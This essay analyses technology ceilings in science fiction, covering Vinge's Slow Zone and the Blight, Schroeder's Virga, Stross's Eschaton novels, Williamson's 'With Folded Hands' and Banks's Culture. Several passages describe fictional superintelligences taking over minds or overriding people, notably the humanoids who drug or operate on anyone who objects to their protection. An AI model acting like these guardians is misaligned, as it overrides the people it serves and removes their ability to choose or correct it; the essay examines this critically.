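The *Out of Band II* sets out to reach Countermeasure and rescue the children, and the Blight sends a fleet after it. The depth handicaps this fleet, which the Blight put together in a hurry from whatever was nearby, and Sandor expects it to perform worse as it descends. It could still destroy the Tines' whole solar system. Other civilisations have blamed humans for the Blight and destroyed Sjandra Kei. Pham and Ravna talk to the survivors of Sjandra Kei's security fleet, who have been hunting the killers, and hope to persuade them to attack the Blight's ships as well.

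The attack doesn't stop the pursuit, but it destroys every enemy ship that has a ramscoop. This turns out to matter a great deal.

When Ravna finds Pham in the children's ship, the Blight's fleet is about forty-five hours away. He is sitting inside Countermeasure, which has grown out of the walls into a mass of shifting light. He tells her that Countermeasure has been trying to act for some time, causing the recent storms in the Zones, but lacked coordination. With the godshatter's help, he can now guide it.

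First he pulls the boundary inward, so that conditions around the planet become like those in the High Beyond, or perhaps the lowest part of the Transcend. The energy for this comes from the planet's sun, which fades until the stars are brighter. At first the change helps the enemy fleet, whose speed rises to twenty light years an hour, then thirty. Soon the fleet is thirty light years away and five minutes from arriving, a speed of about 360 light years an hour. Ravna can't see why he would want this.

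Pham compares the boundary's retreat to the sea drawing back before a tsunami. With the boundary lower, Countermeasure can do something that was impossible at the bottom of the Beyond, and something far away responds. The Slow Zone then surges outward past the planet and the fleet. The fleet's faster-than-light drives stop working thirty light years out. Without ramscoops, it will need about a thousand years to cover the remaining distance, at a speed Vinge's note puts at 3% of the speed of light.

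The sun comes back, but the surge kills Pham, who has merged with Countermeasure and Old One's last fragments. None of the three can survive in the Slow Zone.

The surge has to go much farther than the fleet to stop the Blight itself, which is near the top of the galaxy. When Ravna asks how high it will rise, Pham answers, "A thousand light-years? Ten thousand? I'm not sure." He says it may reach into the Transcend and seal off the Blight there, and he thinks this must be what happened the first time. Sandor guessed that the Blight's earlier appearance marks the beginning of recorded history. Pham says nobody believes in such a surge because nobody is left to record it.

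The novel never gives an exact death toll. Chapter 41 calls Countermeasure "a savior that was going to kill a million civilizations" and says trillions of people lived in peace in the regions above. Tropedia's *Zones of Thought* says the surge killed trillions, but no figure in the chapter supports that number. Tropedia also notes that the affected region is small compared with the whole Beyond.

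Many people would probably have died at once. Anything that floated on antigravity would have fallen, including cities built like Relay's docks. Ships travelling between stars would have lost their drives, and most of those in the Middle and High Beyond had no reason to carry ramscoops. People on a planet that could feed itself may have survived, since the Slow Zone doesn't reduce human intelligence, but they lost contact with every other world. A LibraryThing member's review describes a regular contributor to the Known Net who had scolded others for complaining about massacres and who ends by pleading for anyone to reply.

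EBSCO says the surge set back a substantial part of high civilisation "for some period of time". This sounds too mild, because the narrator calls the new Slow Zone as deep as Earth's "and as permanent".

Sources also disagree about whether the surge destroyed the Blight. Tropedia says it did, because the Blight depended on technology that works only high in the Beyond. SF Encyclopedia says that in *The Children of the Sky*, set ten years later, the Blight is still destroying the cultures in its path. Pham uses the word "encyst", which means to enclose something, as a body does with a parasite. The fleet is also intact, apart from its fastest ships, and still thirty light years from the Tines. It seems safest to say that the surge trapped the Blight and gave its enemies time.

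### How good is the protection?

The Slow Zone protects its people from Powers very well, whether or not anyone meant it to. No Power can think there, and the machines a Power would send either fail or become extremely slow. Someone on Earth who has never heard of the Transcend is as safe from it as an expert. The Eschaton gives less protection to a farmer whose neighbours are reckless. The Slow Zone's main weakness is that it doesn't stop simple weapons. A rock thrown from the Beyond would keep moving after it crossed the boundary, and the Blight's fleet could still destroy the Tines' planet if it arrived in a thousand years with working bombs.

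The Beyond is much more exposed. Its people can get better machines by moving up, but this also brings them closer to the Powers. The Blight first took over the High Beyond, which has the best technology. Those in the middle and at the bottom had more time, but the Blight reached them too, through archives, fleets and the Skroderiders' machines. The Zones as they stood would not have stopped it. Stopping it took an ancient device and a dead Power's programs, which a man happened to be carrying, and it took the Beyond away from many of the people who lived there.

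The surge also leaves most of the galaxy as exposed as before. Most of the Beyond remains, and so does the Transcend above it, where another expedition could open another archive. Sandor's warning about copies still applies, because the victors of the first war apparently searched for every copy of the Blight's instructions, but they missed at least one.

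## What do people lose by living under the limit?

The Slow Zone protects its people from Powers, but it also limits what they can achieve, even when no Power is near. *A Deepness in the Sky* is about people who live under this limit without knowing its cause. They never get the inventions their ancestors expected, and their civilisations keep collapsing.

### The Age of Failed Dreams

The humans in the novel look back on an Age of Failed Dreams, when people learned that the technologies they had most hoped for would not work. Reactor lists artificial intelligence, faster-than-light travel and really good life extension, all of which stayed out of reach as people pursued them. Walton, in *A Finite Future*, adds machine translation and uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer. People do have better medicine, ramscoop ships and coldsleep, in which travellers lie frozen for years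 at a time. Walton says they will never have anything else.

Most people alive today would accept life under this limit. In a passage that Hanson (1999) quotes, Hal Finney put the longest lifespans in the novel at 300 to 500 years. His *Review of Vinge's Deepness in the Sky* still called this "a depressingly limited future". He was writing on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would remove most human limits. Brown (1999) replied that Vinge had shown a future most people would think wildly optimistic to be a dystopia. "Dystopia" seems too strong for a place where people live for centuries, but the disappointment is real, because their ancestors had expected much more.

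The list also argued about whether a single limit could explain all the failures. Finney thought that software projects in the Slow Zone bog down in their own complexity before anyone reaches human-level AI, and another message reported that Vinge had suggested the Zones are limits on computation. Hanson, an economist, supposed that complexity might also explain the limits on life extension. He found the lack of progress in physics more arbitrary. The lack of nanotechnology puzzled him more, since one human system had come close to it. That system sold the traders a dust of tiny networked devices that became essential to their starships, yet it was particularly bad at life extension. He was perhaps most puzzled that people use so little of the material around each star, where populations never grow beyond billions.

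With so little left to invent, programmers have become archaeologists. The Qeng Ho, the traders at the centre of the novel, have kept thousands of years of software, so almost any program they might want is already in the archive. Programmers find it, learn its bugs and fit it to other old programs. Even the traders' clock still counts seconds from the zero point of an early computer operating system, though they believe it starts at the first Moon landing, about six months earlier.

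*Read Two Chapters From Vernor Vinge's A Deepness in the Sky* (2023), an authorised extract, introduces Ezr Vinh, a nineteen-year-old apprentice trader who specialises in the history of the "Dawn Age", the period of horses, aeroplanes and commissars. The period attracts him because people then were discovering everything for the first time. His friends mostly find his interest puzzling.

Slow ships also separate people from their families. Ezr expects to see his parents again in "a century or three", when he will be ten or fifteen years older. Qiwi Lin Lisolet joined the same expedition at eight and is now about fourteen. She spent much of her childhood awake between the stars with only a few adults for company, often not including her parents.

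### Why civilisations keep falling

Planetary civilisations in the novel climb to the highest level the Slow Zone allows and then fall, sometimes so far that outsiders have to resettle the planet. According to Finney's review, Earth has wiped itself out four times. The traders treat this as a normal part of business. They think the Spiders, the aliens both human expeditions have come to find, are probably "safe and tractable", like fallen human civilisations. An officer from the rival expedition, the Emergents, recommends getting to people before they have technology, or before they have rebuilt it.

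The novel explains this most fully through Namqem, a rich system of city-covered moons that runs on distributed automation. Its government avoids corruption and central planning and leaves most decisions to private enterprise. Each decade, it allocates resources a little better and its safety margins shrink.

To take an invented example, suppose a moon imports its food and keeps ninety days' supply in store. It cuts this stock to sixty days, then thirty, then fifteen. Each cut saves money and looks safe, because no ship has been more than ten days late in living memory. Then a software fault closes the docks for twenty days. With the original stock, this would have been a nuisance. Instead, people go hungry, the workers who make reactor parts stop turning up, and other moons that had also cut their stocks run short of those parts.

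At that point the government has to take direct control, which it had sensibly avoided until then. A character sums up the problem: "the complexity of your own successes would eventually get you."

The ceiling makes this worse in two ways. A society that has reached the limit can't get richer by inventing things, so it has few options besides trimming its reserves. It also can't build a machine clever enough to understand the whole system and foresee the failure. But the pressure to trim comes from ordinary competition, which exists without any ceiling, and some of the collapses have other causes. Stoddard and Grossberg, in *Interstellar travel, mercantile networks, bureaucracy and decentralization*, name collectivism and statism alongside "subtle computational failures".

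Hanson doubted that any of this could account for falls so much worse than Rome's. The worst weapons he remembered in the story were nuclear bombs, and he wasn't sure they could destroy a civilisation so thoroughly. Dai (1999) pointed out that the novel also has biological weapons. Dai thought Vinge's central assumption was that no stable society is possible in the Slow Zone, or that nobody there can find one. Governments would then try to delay the collapse by restricting growth and dangerous research. If Dai is right, these restrictions leave the Slow Zone's people poorer than its physics requires.

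The loose trading network between the stars seems to survive, so Hanson then asked why a single solar system couldn't break up into thousands of places with equally weak ties. Yudkowsky (1999) answered that where people can communicate quickly, more efficient forms of organisation will outcompete the loose one. This fits Namqem, where a moon that kept ninety days of food would lose business to one that kept fifteen. Yudkowsky's answer also suggests that the distances separating Ezr from his parents do some good, since they stop a collapse in one system from spreading to the next.

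The traders soften the falls by broadcasting part of what they know to anyone who can listen. Qiwi says that without those broadcasts the Emergents would still be squatting in their own ruins. Still, Finney, whom Hanson quotes in a later message, wondered whether people who had been through a few cycles might become fatalistic and stop attempting anything very large.

### Focus

Automation in the Slow Zone is good, but it can't replace human judgement. Machines do most of the work in the Qeng Ho's bacteria tanks, but they can't make some of the decisions, so Ezr and Qiwi clean the filters themselves. The Qeng Ho traders rely on apprentices and hired specialists for such work, while the Emergents use Focus, a procedure that turns a person into an obsessive specialist.

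Focus depends on a virus called mindrot, which began as a plague on the Emergents' home world. The Emergents later learned to control it and use it as a weapon. At a welcoming banquet they infect the Qeng Ho with a slow-acting strain, and they time their ambush for when the symptoms begin.

A technician Focuses somebody by manipulating a virus that has infected the victim's brain. The virus produces molecules that respond to magnetism, so a machine similar to a hospital MRI scanner can act on them from outside the skull. The technician makes the virus release neurotoxins in chosen regions of the brain, which leaves the victim obsessed with a single idea or speciality. A manager then gives the victim work in that field, using them like a very clever appliance.

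Before Ezr learns about Focus, he explains why it ought to be impossible. Trixia Bonsol, a linguist on his expedition, tells him after the banquet that the Emergents talk like people who are used to owning others. He replies, "Technical people don't make good slaves," because things fall apart without their wholehearted cooperation. His argument is sensible for ordinary slavery, since an overseer can force somebody to dig but can't force them to care whether a program has a subtle error. Focus gets round this by leaving the victim with nothing else to care about. Trixia has already noticed a possible sign of it in the banquet hall, where the wall paintings show every thread of grass and, she says, weren't made by normal, happy people.

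The ceiling creates the demand for Focus. In the Beyond, machines could do much of this work, so there would be little to gain from damaging a linguist's brain. But the Emergents choose slavery even though they can see another solution. The Qeng Ho live under the same ceiling and have the same shortage of judgement, yet they pay people for it, and they arrive with faster ships and more scientists than the Emergents have.

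Pham Nuwen's reaction makes it harder to argue that the ceiling is blameless. Pham is a hero of the Qeng Ho who is living in the fleet under a false name. All his life he has wanted an interstellar empire that would end the cycle of collapse, and he comes to see Focus as the missing means of building it. Presumably Focused planners could hold such an empire together when neither machines nor ordinary officials can. Ezr confronts him. Once Pham learns more about what Focus does to its victims, he decides the harm is too great, and by the end he plans to free every Focused person in Emergent space.

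The ceiling can make slavery look like the solution to a terrible problem, even to somebody who isn't cruel. It doesn't force anyone to adopt slavery, and most of the blame belongs to the people who do. Removing the ceiling wouldn't end enslavement either, since the Blight takes over Greenstalk's mind in the Beyond, where it already has plenty of clever machines.

### Castaways from the Beyond

The humans in *The Children of the Sky* are mostly young refugees from the High Beyond. The surge has left them among the Tines, in a medieval world that is now deep in the Slow Zone. Unlike people who grow up in the Slow Zone, they have not had generations to get used to it.

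Ten years later, some still struggle with ordinary objects. Letson (2011) writes in *Russell Letson reviews Vernor Vinge* that they find it hard to get used to things that are so dumb somebody has to operate them and that might even malfunction. Stoddard (2011) adds in *Children of the Sky* that much of what they know doesn't apply in the Slow Zone.

In Reactor's *Children of the Sky (Excerpt)* (2011), a Tine called Vendacious tells a rich industrialist that the humans don't understand much of their equipment and can't make more of it, so devices such as their antigravity flier will eventually wear out. He also says that they can't do arithmetic that any street haggler could. Vendacious is a convicted traitor with something to sell, and he wants the humans to sound stupid. But he is probably right about the flier, because antigravity fabric wore out quickly even in the Beyond, where people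 could buy replacements.

The castaways disagree about what to rebuild first. Ravna, the librarian who acts as their leader and substitute parent, is preparing for the arrival of what remains of the Blight's fleet. Many of the older Children would rather work on medicine and get back the long lives they grew up expecting. Their preference is reasonable, though Letson puts part of it down to "spoiled-adolescent discontent". If the fleet really takes a thousand years to arrive, everyone now on the planet will die of old age long before then without better medicine.

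Some of the Children, known as Deniers, also doubt the story of why they are there. They went to sleep in a world with families and friends and woke up among aliens, with only one human adult to tell them what had happened. They can't believe that their parents were foolish enough to wake a malign Power. The most extreme Deniers believe that the Blight's fleet is a rescue mission and that Ravna is incompetent or worse. If they were right, Countermeasure would have taken the Beyond away from them for no reason.

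They are wrong, and Vendacious and an ambitious older Child use their doubts to organise a coup against Ravna. The surge may well have saved them, but they have only somebody else's word for that, and they see what they lost to it whenever someone falls ill.

Scarcity also changes how people treat each other. Stoddard describes Ravna comparing the High Beyond, where a sharp trader gets ahead by knowing the customer well, with the bad parts of the Slow Zone, where people get ahead only by diminishing others. Ravna settles on something in between, based on politics and non-violent manoeuvring. Her preference for trade over force works in the end, so decent behaviour is still possible under the ceiling, though it seems riskier.

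### Dark and paperwork in Virga

Fusion power works in Virga, so its people lose less in that respect than people in the Slow Zone. But they lose more in electronics, because the field suppresses devices that today's readers take for granted.

The most serious loss is probably in medicine. If the field stops machines that process information, a Virgan hospital would have no body scanners, electronic monitors or gene sequencers. It could roughly match a good hospital of the 1930s, with antiseptics, vaccines, surgery and perhaps X-rays, since photographic film would still work.

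The field also affects how people govern. Letson quotes Antaea Argyre's argument in the last book that tyranny "is shaped by the command-and-control mechanisms that are available", more than by which class is in charge. A ruler with computers can watch and direct people automatically, but Virga's rulers have to work through offices, clerks and files. Antaea concludes that Virgans are doomed to lives "straitjacketed by bureaucratic governance". "Doomed" may be an exaggeration, since Letson mentions that earlier volumes explored revolution and a "rights currency". But Antaea is right that a technology ceiling favours some kinds of government over others.

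The field is harder to blame for Virga's ignorance. People there can't search a library by computer, but they can print books, and the Eternists in Sere have to confiscate books to control what people know.

Scarce sunlight causes much of Virga's politics and poverty, including Aerie's dependence on Slipstream. Slipstream's sun is tied to a drifting asteroid that provides the country's wealth, so the country migrates through Virga and comes into conflict with other nations. People who live outside the lit regions have no harvests or warmth.

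The field makes the shortage of light much harder to fix, although it doesn't cause the darkness. If engineers in Aerie had computers, they might work out for themselves how to make the core of a sun. As it is, a poor country has to buy the parts, go without light, or accept a stronger neighbour's terms.

### What the limit preserves

The first argument for the limit is that people under it still have to do things themselves. In the opening chapters of *A Deepness in the Sky*, the Qeng Ho's leaders can't agree on whether to cooperate with the Emergents, keep their distance, go home or attack first. They are so deadlocked that they ask Ezr, an apprentice whose family owns two of the ships. He stammers, thinks it over and recommends staying, with everyone on guard. The captain accepts his advice, which nobody would need in the Transcend.

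The episode offers mixed support for the value of human choice, because the Emergents have already infected the guests at the banquet. Ezr's decision matters to him and to everyone in the fleet, but he makes it too late and without the one fact he needs.

Limits also keep societies different from one another. The Qeng Ho have collected the best work of a hundred civilisations, which could develop separately because no one could reach them quickly or rule them from a distance. Virga has dozens of suns and many nations, and Slipstream can conquer Aerie but not every nation. Nobody in either setting can build the superintelligence that would make these differences irrelevant.

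Schroeder's series also makes an argument about bodies. Horton takes its main theme to be how humans can live with artificial intelligence, and the danger of a life too far removed from real nature and real bodies. He sees a conflict between Artificial Nature and minds that the natural world can still affect because they are fundamentally embodied. The reasoning seems to be that a body has needs its owner didn't choose, such as food, warmth and sleep, and these give effort a point. A mind that can edit its surroundings and its own wishes faces no such demands. Keir Chen's story gives this some support, since he discovers new kinds of experience in Virga after losing his extended senses.

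This argument is more convincing as a description of what people might lose outside Virga than as a defence of everything they lack inside it. It gives people a reason not to give up their bodies and merge with a machine, but it doesn't obviously give them a reason to go without pacemakers or radios, since people who use those still have bodies.

Walton finds that most people in the Slow Zone are content with the technology they have. They want to make a living, fall in love, have children and understand the new aliens, and the ceiling prevents none of this. Pham always wants more, and so do the Spiders, who are in the middle of an industrial revolution. Walton considers the book cheerful and optimistic even though awful things happen in it.

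The trouble with this defence is that the people who praise the limit are seldom the ones who die of diseases that doctors elsewhere can treat. Walton and Horton are readers who can go to a modern hospital. Nor is it an answer that people living under the limit may be content, because people can get used to burying their children, as most of humanity did for most of its history. Pham and the Deniers, who know or suspect that something better is possible, are not content.

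Defenders of the limit can reply that people in Virga could not get better medicine without also letting in Artificial Nature. When Mahallan turned the field off for one battle, Artificial Nature began to enter almost at once, and a patient cured by its machines might soon have had no separate life left to enjoy. The Deniers' complaint has the same weakness, since without the surge the Blight's fleet would have reached them within minutes.

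This reply is strong for those two cases, but it justifies only the losses that the protection requires. If a field could stop Artificial Nature and still let a heart monitor run, the defenders could not justify depriving a patient who needs one. The Renaissance refugees in Aethyr live outside the field and keep their advanced technology, at least for a while. The Eschaton's subjects have AIs and cornucopia machines because its rule forbids only one dangerous use of technology.

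The ceiling doesn't prevent catastrophe either. People in the Slow Zone have emptied Earth four times without a Power being involved. Each time, other people lived far enough away to survive and close enough to come back and resettle it. Absorption by a superintelligence might leave nobody to do that. This is a good reason for humanity as a whole to prefer the ceiling, but it would be little comfort to anyone living on Earth during one of the collapses.

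## What does a guardian with one rule let people do to each other?

None of the three ceilings stops people from killing each other. The ceilings in Virga and the Slow Zone come from a machine and a law of physics, neither of which can decide to step in. The Eschaton can, and it could probably end any war in human space. According to a reader's review on Goodreads (2018), it ignores human affairs as long as nobody meddles with time travel.

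People even fight over the Eschaton itself. It begins its message by saying that it isn't a god, but TV Tropes mentions communities that worship it anyway and are belligerent towards people who believe the message. Bloggers make a good living reporting on these conflicts. The Eschaton apparently hasn't sent a second message, though one might settle the argument.

The Eschaton also leaves smaller emergencies to humans. Early in *Iron Sunrise*, a man on Earth who believes he is the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin gets an eviction notice and threatens to set off a nuclear bomb. Rachel Mansour, the UN agent, has to negotiate with him.

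### The New Republic's own ceiling

The New Republic has two technology ceilings. The Eschaton forbids it to travel in time, and its own government forbids nearly everything invented since about 1900. Many of the original settlers remembered the economic upheaval in Eastern Europe after communism fell. The colony later fought a civil war, and the winners destroyed its last cornucopia machine and set up a feudal state. They justified restricting technology as a way to guarantee everybody a place in society. A cobbler in such a state needn't fear losing his trade to a machine, but his children may have little chance of entering a different trade.

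According to Risingshadow's *Timelike Diplomacy*, the New Republic has outlawed virtually all advanced technology except what it needs for interstellar war. The navy has faster-than-light drives, but most citizens are not allowed to own a telephone. If the rulers thought advanced machines were bad for people, they would presumably keep them from the navy too, so the ban looks more like a way to control who holds power.

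In the discussion that Lebkowsky opened, Stross said that believers in this kind of state want enlightened philosophers to lead everyone else. Capable people with less insight than the philosophers become gentlemen and warriors, who defend the hierarchy. These believers regard a society that offers everyone opportunities as decadent. Restricting tools and ideas helps preserve the hierarchy because, as Stross put it, a serf without them "won't even know something better is possible".

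The New Republic's technology ban has lasted for generations, although Vinge argues that competition defeats such bans. It has probably survived because no stronger neighbour wanted anything the New Republic had. The ban fails on Rochard's World as soon as someone arrives who is willing to give the technology away.

### The Festival's gifts

*Singularity Sky* opens with telephones falling from the sky onto the streets of Novy Petrograd, a city on Rochard's World. The Festival offers people who pick one up whatever they want if they tell it something it doesn't already know. Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (72)*, says the Festival trades molecular assemblers and other advanced technology for information and entertainment.

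The Festival began as a project to repair the galaxy's information networks, and it treats censorship as a fault in them. It doesn't want territory or power. According to TV Tropes, Stross has confirmed that he based it on the Edinburgh Festival, which is why Critics, Mimes and a Fringe travel with it.

Burya Rubenstein, a revolutionary whom the government exiled to Rochard's World, offers a political tract about what a sudden singularity would do to a repressive regime, and asks for a cornucopia machine in return. One is enough, because these machines can copy themselves. If each took a day to make a copy, there would be more than a thousand after ten days. Scarcity disappears on Rochard's World within days, and the government loses its hold over people because they no longer need it.

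But people who can have anything don't need a revolutionary committee either. Rubenstein's followers become as rigid as the officials they are fighting, and the public loses interest in both. Stross joked that the revolutionaries were products of their own society and wanted to hold a revolution "the way great-grandpappy ran one".

The Festival grants wishes without asking whether they are wise. The planet's governor, Duke Felix Politkovsky, asks to be a boy again, with three loyal animal companions and exciting adventures. He gets his wish and comes to regret it, because some of the adventures involve attempts to kill him. The Mimes, who are among the worst dangers, throw pies full of tiny machines that turn anyone they hit into another Mime. Self-replicating robots roam the countryside, farms float in spheres, and many people alter themselves until they are no longer human.

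Stross said that all this brought "transient wealth" along with headaches and atrocities, but didn't fundamentally change the people there. Most of them drifted back to what they knew, because the new technology was unreliable and could kill anyone who didn't know how to use it. They had no time to learn and nobody to teach them. A farmer who had never used a telephone now owned a machine that could make almost anything, including things he had no way to recognise as dangerous.

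Stross also doubted that tools alone could make people free. He thought access to tools and ideas was a good start, but that people also need equality before the law and the freedom to hold unpopular opinions. Few people can be self-sufficient, because learning any skill takes time. He would have liked to make his own shoes, but didn't have time to learn how. A machine also can't satisfy wishes that conflict. If somebody's idea of fulfilment includes a hundred square kilometres of wilderness, a cornucopia machine won't help much on a planet with fifty billion people.

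After the Festival leaves, survivors who want their old lives back settle in Novy Petrograd, where officers from the defeated fleet restore imperial authority. Others go to Plotsk, where Mansour and Martin Springfield, the engineer who sabotaged the fleet's engines, open a small shop that offers "access to tools and ideas".

The people in Novy Petrograd were choosing between the only society they knew how to live in and a countryside full of Mimes. Their choice shows how little freedom people may gain when a ceiling disappears overnight, but it doesn't show that they had been right to live under one. The UN had planned something similar on a smaller scale. Mansour's original mission was to give Rubenstein a cornucopia machine, though he no longer needs it by the time she finds him.

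The Eschaton could presumably have kept the Festival away, which would have saved the Mimes' victims but also protected the secret police and the censors. A guardian that wanted to prevent harm on Rochard's World would have had to decide whether the Festival was attacking people or setting them free, when the Festival was doing some of both.

### Moscow and New Dresden

The deaths in *Iron Sunrise* are harder to excuse. Moscow is a peaceful, prosperous trading planet with a sun much like Earth's. Stars of this type don't explode on their own, but this one explodes with about a hundredth of the energy of a supernova. According to Fourmilab, the blast kills everything on Moscow the instant it arrives and destroys the planet within an hour.

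To deter a surprise attack, Moscow kept a fleet of slower-than-light ships with planet-wrecking weapons, so that anybody who destroyed Moscow would lose their own world too. The threat works only if the fleet retaliates even when everybody at home is dead. The fleet is therefore already on its way to New Dresden, a planet that had a non-violent trade dispute with Moscow. According to Risingshadow's *Iron Sunrise*, New Dresden had nothing to do with the explosion.

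Nobody can find the ships in flight, but Moscow's surviving ambassadors, who were posted to other systems, can still send them orders:

- Two ambassadors together can recall the fleet.
- Three together can send a code that cancels the recall and makes the fleet ignore all later messages. This is presumably a defence against an enemy who captures ambassadors and forces them to call off the attack.

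Somebody is murdering the ambassadors. If fewer than two are left, nobody will be able to recall the fleet, and it will reach New Dresden in thirty-five years. The planet has eight hundred million inhabitants, so ships would have to take away about 63,000 people every day to evacuate it in time.

The trail leads to the ReMastered, a totalitarian movement that wants to replace the Eschaton. According to TV Tropes, their philosophy is a version of Nazism, redesigned to be just as unpleasant but without the flaws that made the original destroy itself. They also copy people's minds into storage. In the reader's review *Iron Sunrise, By Charlie Stross*, elfs (2007) explains that these minds are meant for an "unborn god", which may or may not exist in the future and will possess the thoughts of everyone the ReMastered have stored. Fourmilab compares this to the physicist Frank Tipler's Omega Point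 theory, in which a computer of unlimited power at the end of the universe resurrects everyone.

For a believer, killing somebody whose mind is in storage isn't final, which makes it easier to do. The dead can also be used as hostages. Portia Hoechst, a ReMastered commander, kills the girlfriend of her subordinate Franz, then keeps him obedient by holding out the possibility of bringing his girlfriend back.

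The ReMastered make the Eschaton look better. The Eschaton doesn't demand worship and leaves people's minds alone, while the ReMastered's god would own both the living and the dead. People who resent the Eschaton for standing by would have much more to fear from that god.

### What the Eschaton knew

The Eschaton probably failed to enforce its rule when Moscow was destroyed, rather than choosing to respect human freedom. TV Tropes describes the explosion as the accidental result of a weapons test, and the weapon seems to have worked by violating causality. If so, the rule already covered the test, and the Eschaton had a selfish reason to stop it, whatever it felt about the people of Moscow.

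The most likely explanation is that the Eschaton didn't know, since it has no memories of the ReMastered from the future. It usually has little need for spies because it receives messages from its own future, but it had to learn about the ReMastered in the ordinary way, through people like Wednesday.

The Eschaton, under the name Herman, had befriended Wednesday years before the star exploded. This could mean it expected trouble in Moscow's system, but it also had agents elsewhere. Wednesday ran her dangerous errand on the space station after the explosion, while the blast was still on its way, and by then Herman could only collect evidence.

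Wednesday came away with the evidence, and Risingshadow's blurb calls her the one person who knows who destroyed Moscow, though she "has no idea what she knows". Herman could have told her why she was in danger. He helped her escape on an interstellar liner, but only after the attack that killed her family. He was a poor protector, because he either didn't foresee the attack or didn't warn the family.

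New Dresden is a clearer test of the Eschaton's restraint. The revenge fleet travels slower than light, so it doesn't violate causality and the rule gives the Eschaton no reason to stop it. Mansour and Springfield, who has a private line to the Eschaton, do most of the work of saving the planet. Helping them also helps the Eschaton find out who attacked Moscow, so it may not be acting out of concern for New Dresden. According to TV Tropes, the disaster is averted, so readers never learn whether the Eschaton would have let eight hundred million people die if the humans had failed.

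### Why Stross ended the series

The conflict with the ReMastered has no ending. At the close of *Iron Sunrise*, Mansour discovers that they have infiltrated Earth, and *Book Note* (DD-B, 2005) complained that the book never resolves the threat to the Eschaton. The ending seems to prepare for a sequel, but Stross didn't write one. According to TV Tropes, he realised that mistakes at the end of the second book had "irretrievably broken" the series' universe. He discussed this in a 2013 blog post, *Crib Sheet: Iron Sunrise*, and *Charles Stross's Eschaton novels* (2013), written by a reader, summed up his explanation as having painted himself into a corner.

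The guardian was probably at least part of the difficulty. The ending suggests that the Eschaton has no memory of the ReMastered because they won, and no later version of it survived to send the memories back. In a third book, if the Eschaton found the ReMastered and erased them, as TV Tropes notes it can do with other threats, there would be no contest to write about. If it lost, nobody would enforce the rule, and Stross would no longer have the plot device that made his starships workable.

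The plot Stross planned supports this reading a little. He called it *Space Pirates of KPMG*, after the accounting firm, and set it ten years after *Singularity Sky*. The disruption on Rochard's World has spread through the whole New Republic, which can't pay its navy, and the crews turn to piracy. They come into conflict with more discreet pirates, who board ships to audit the cargo and make money by trading on the information. Stross gave this book up too, although its plot doesn't need a war between gods, which suggests that the mistakes damaged the whole setting and not just the ReMastered's story.

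He later reused the pirates in a different universe, in *Neptune's Brood*, and seems unlikely to return to the Eschaton. In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Charles Stross* (2025), he listed two space operas among his current projects, neither about the Eschaton. He also said he would avoid long series, so as not to anger readers by leaving one unfinished.

### Is the Eschaton partly to blame?

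In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer asked his readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Most people agree that they should wade in, even though it will ruin their clothes. A person who walks on didn't push the child into the water but has still done something terribly wrong, because saving her would have required so little.

Helping takes the Eschaton even less effort. It used one agent and an error of sixteen microseconds to stop the New Republic's fleet from changing history. The same effort might have disabled Moscow's revenge weapons in the right shipyard, or given the New Republic's subjects a way out of serfdom. A human who ignores a distant famine can say that other people are closer, or that no one person can help everybody. The Eschaton has neither excuse, because it has no equal who could act in its place and it has already moved nine billion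 people in a night.

The Eschaton put these people on their planets and chose their neighbours, so it has some responsibility for how they treat each other.

The Eschaton's rule also forbids the one tool that might have undone the murder of Moscow. A warning sent back to the day before the weapons test might save Moscow's people. Physics may not allow anyone to change the past, but the Eschaton acts as though it does. By forbidding the only possible rescue, it takes on a stronger duty to the victims than a bystander has. The danger of letting everybody rewrite history may well justify the ban, but it doesn't explain why the Eschaton, which could send the warning itself, doesn't do so. Perhaps it fears that saving Moscow would disturb its own past. It would then be putting its own safety above everyone on Moscow, which is consistent with everything else it does.

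The usual defence of a guardian that stands by is that protection has no natural stopping point. Suppose the Eschaton added a second rule, against destroying inhabited planets. Moscow's fleet would have broken it, so the Eschaton would have to stop planets from building such fleets. But any ship that flies fast enough can wreck a planet, so it would have to watch every shipyard and every pilot. It would then struggle to explain why it still let governments kill people more slowly, by starving them or denying them medicine. Each new protection requires more surveillance and more decisions about what counts as harm.

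Mansour makes a version of this argument in *Singularity Sky*. She tells Vassily Muller, the young secret policeman, that Earth gave up trying to suppress dangerous information because "trying to prevent it was worse than the disease itself". Earth's people found they could live with a low background rate of disasters more easily than with total surveillance and censorship. Her argument works for the man with the bomb in his apartment, but it is much weaker for Moscow, because the death of a whole planet is too large to count as part of a low background rate, and no one on Moscow survived to choose between that risk and surveillance.

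### The guardian that prevents everything

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, July 1947) shows where protection without limits could lead. Sledge, a scientist on the distant planet Wing IV, makes a discovery that leads to a devastating war. In remorse, he builds the humanoids, robots that exist to serve and obey men and guard them from harm. They spread from planet to planet and eventually reach the home town of Underhill, who sells ordinary household robots.

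The humanoids put Underhill out of business and take over his house. They won't let anyone drive or cook, because cars and kitchen knives are dangerous, and they fit doors that only they can open. His daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as they do. They also count unhappiness as harm, so they use drugs or brain surgery on people who object. Sledge and Underhill build a weapon to destroy the machine on Wing IV that controls the humanoids, but it fails. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes up cheerful and no longer believes he invented them. Underhill hurriedly assures them he is happy too, and sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

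The humanoids would have prevented the destruction of Moscow, and there would have been no New Republic or ReMastered. Sledge built them because he had seen mass murder and wanted somebody to make it impossible, which is what people blame the Eschaton for not doing.

But the story is weaker evidence against a second rule than it first appears. The humanoids, like the Eschaton, essentially have one rule. It does so much damage because "harm" has no boundary and because the humanoids give no weight to what people want. A ban on destroying inhabited planets would be far narrower. Laws have banned murder for thousands of years without also banning kitchen knives. The Eschaton already uses spies and inspectors and sends children on errands to enforce its present rule, so it can hardly object that a second one would mean watching people.

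Iain M. Banks's Culture novels imagine guardians that fall between these two. In his interview with the Science Fiction Book Club, Stross credited Banks with helping to remake space opera by imagining a dominant galactic power run by left-wing anarchist idealists. Superintelligent machines called Minds manage the Culture. Its citizens do more or less as they like, and its agents secretly interfere in crueller societies to improve them. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture tries to end a rigid caste system on another world and sets off a civil war that kills billions. The Minds meant well and had studied the problem carefully. The New Republic's class order is the sort of target they would choose, and the chaos on Rochard's World suggests the result might have been similar.

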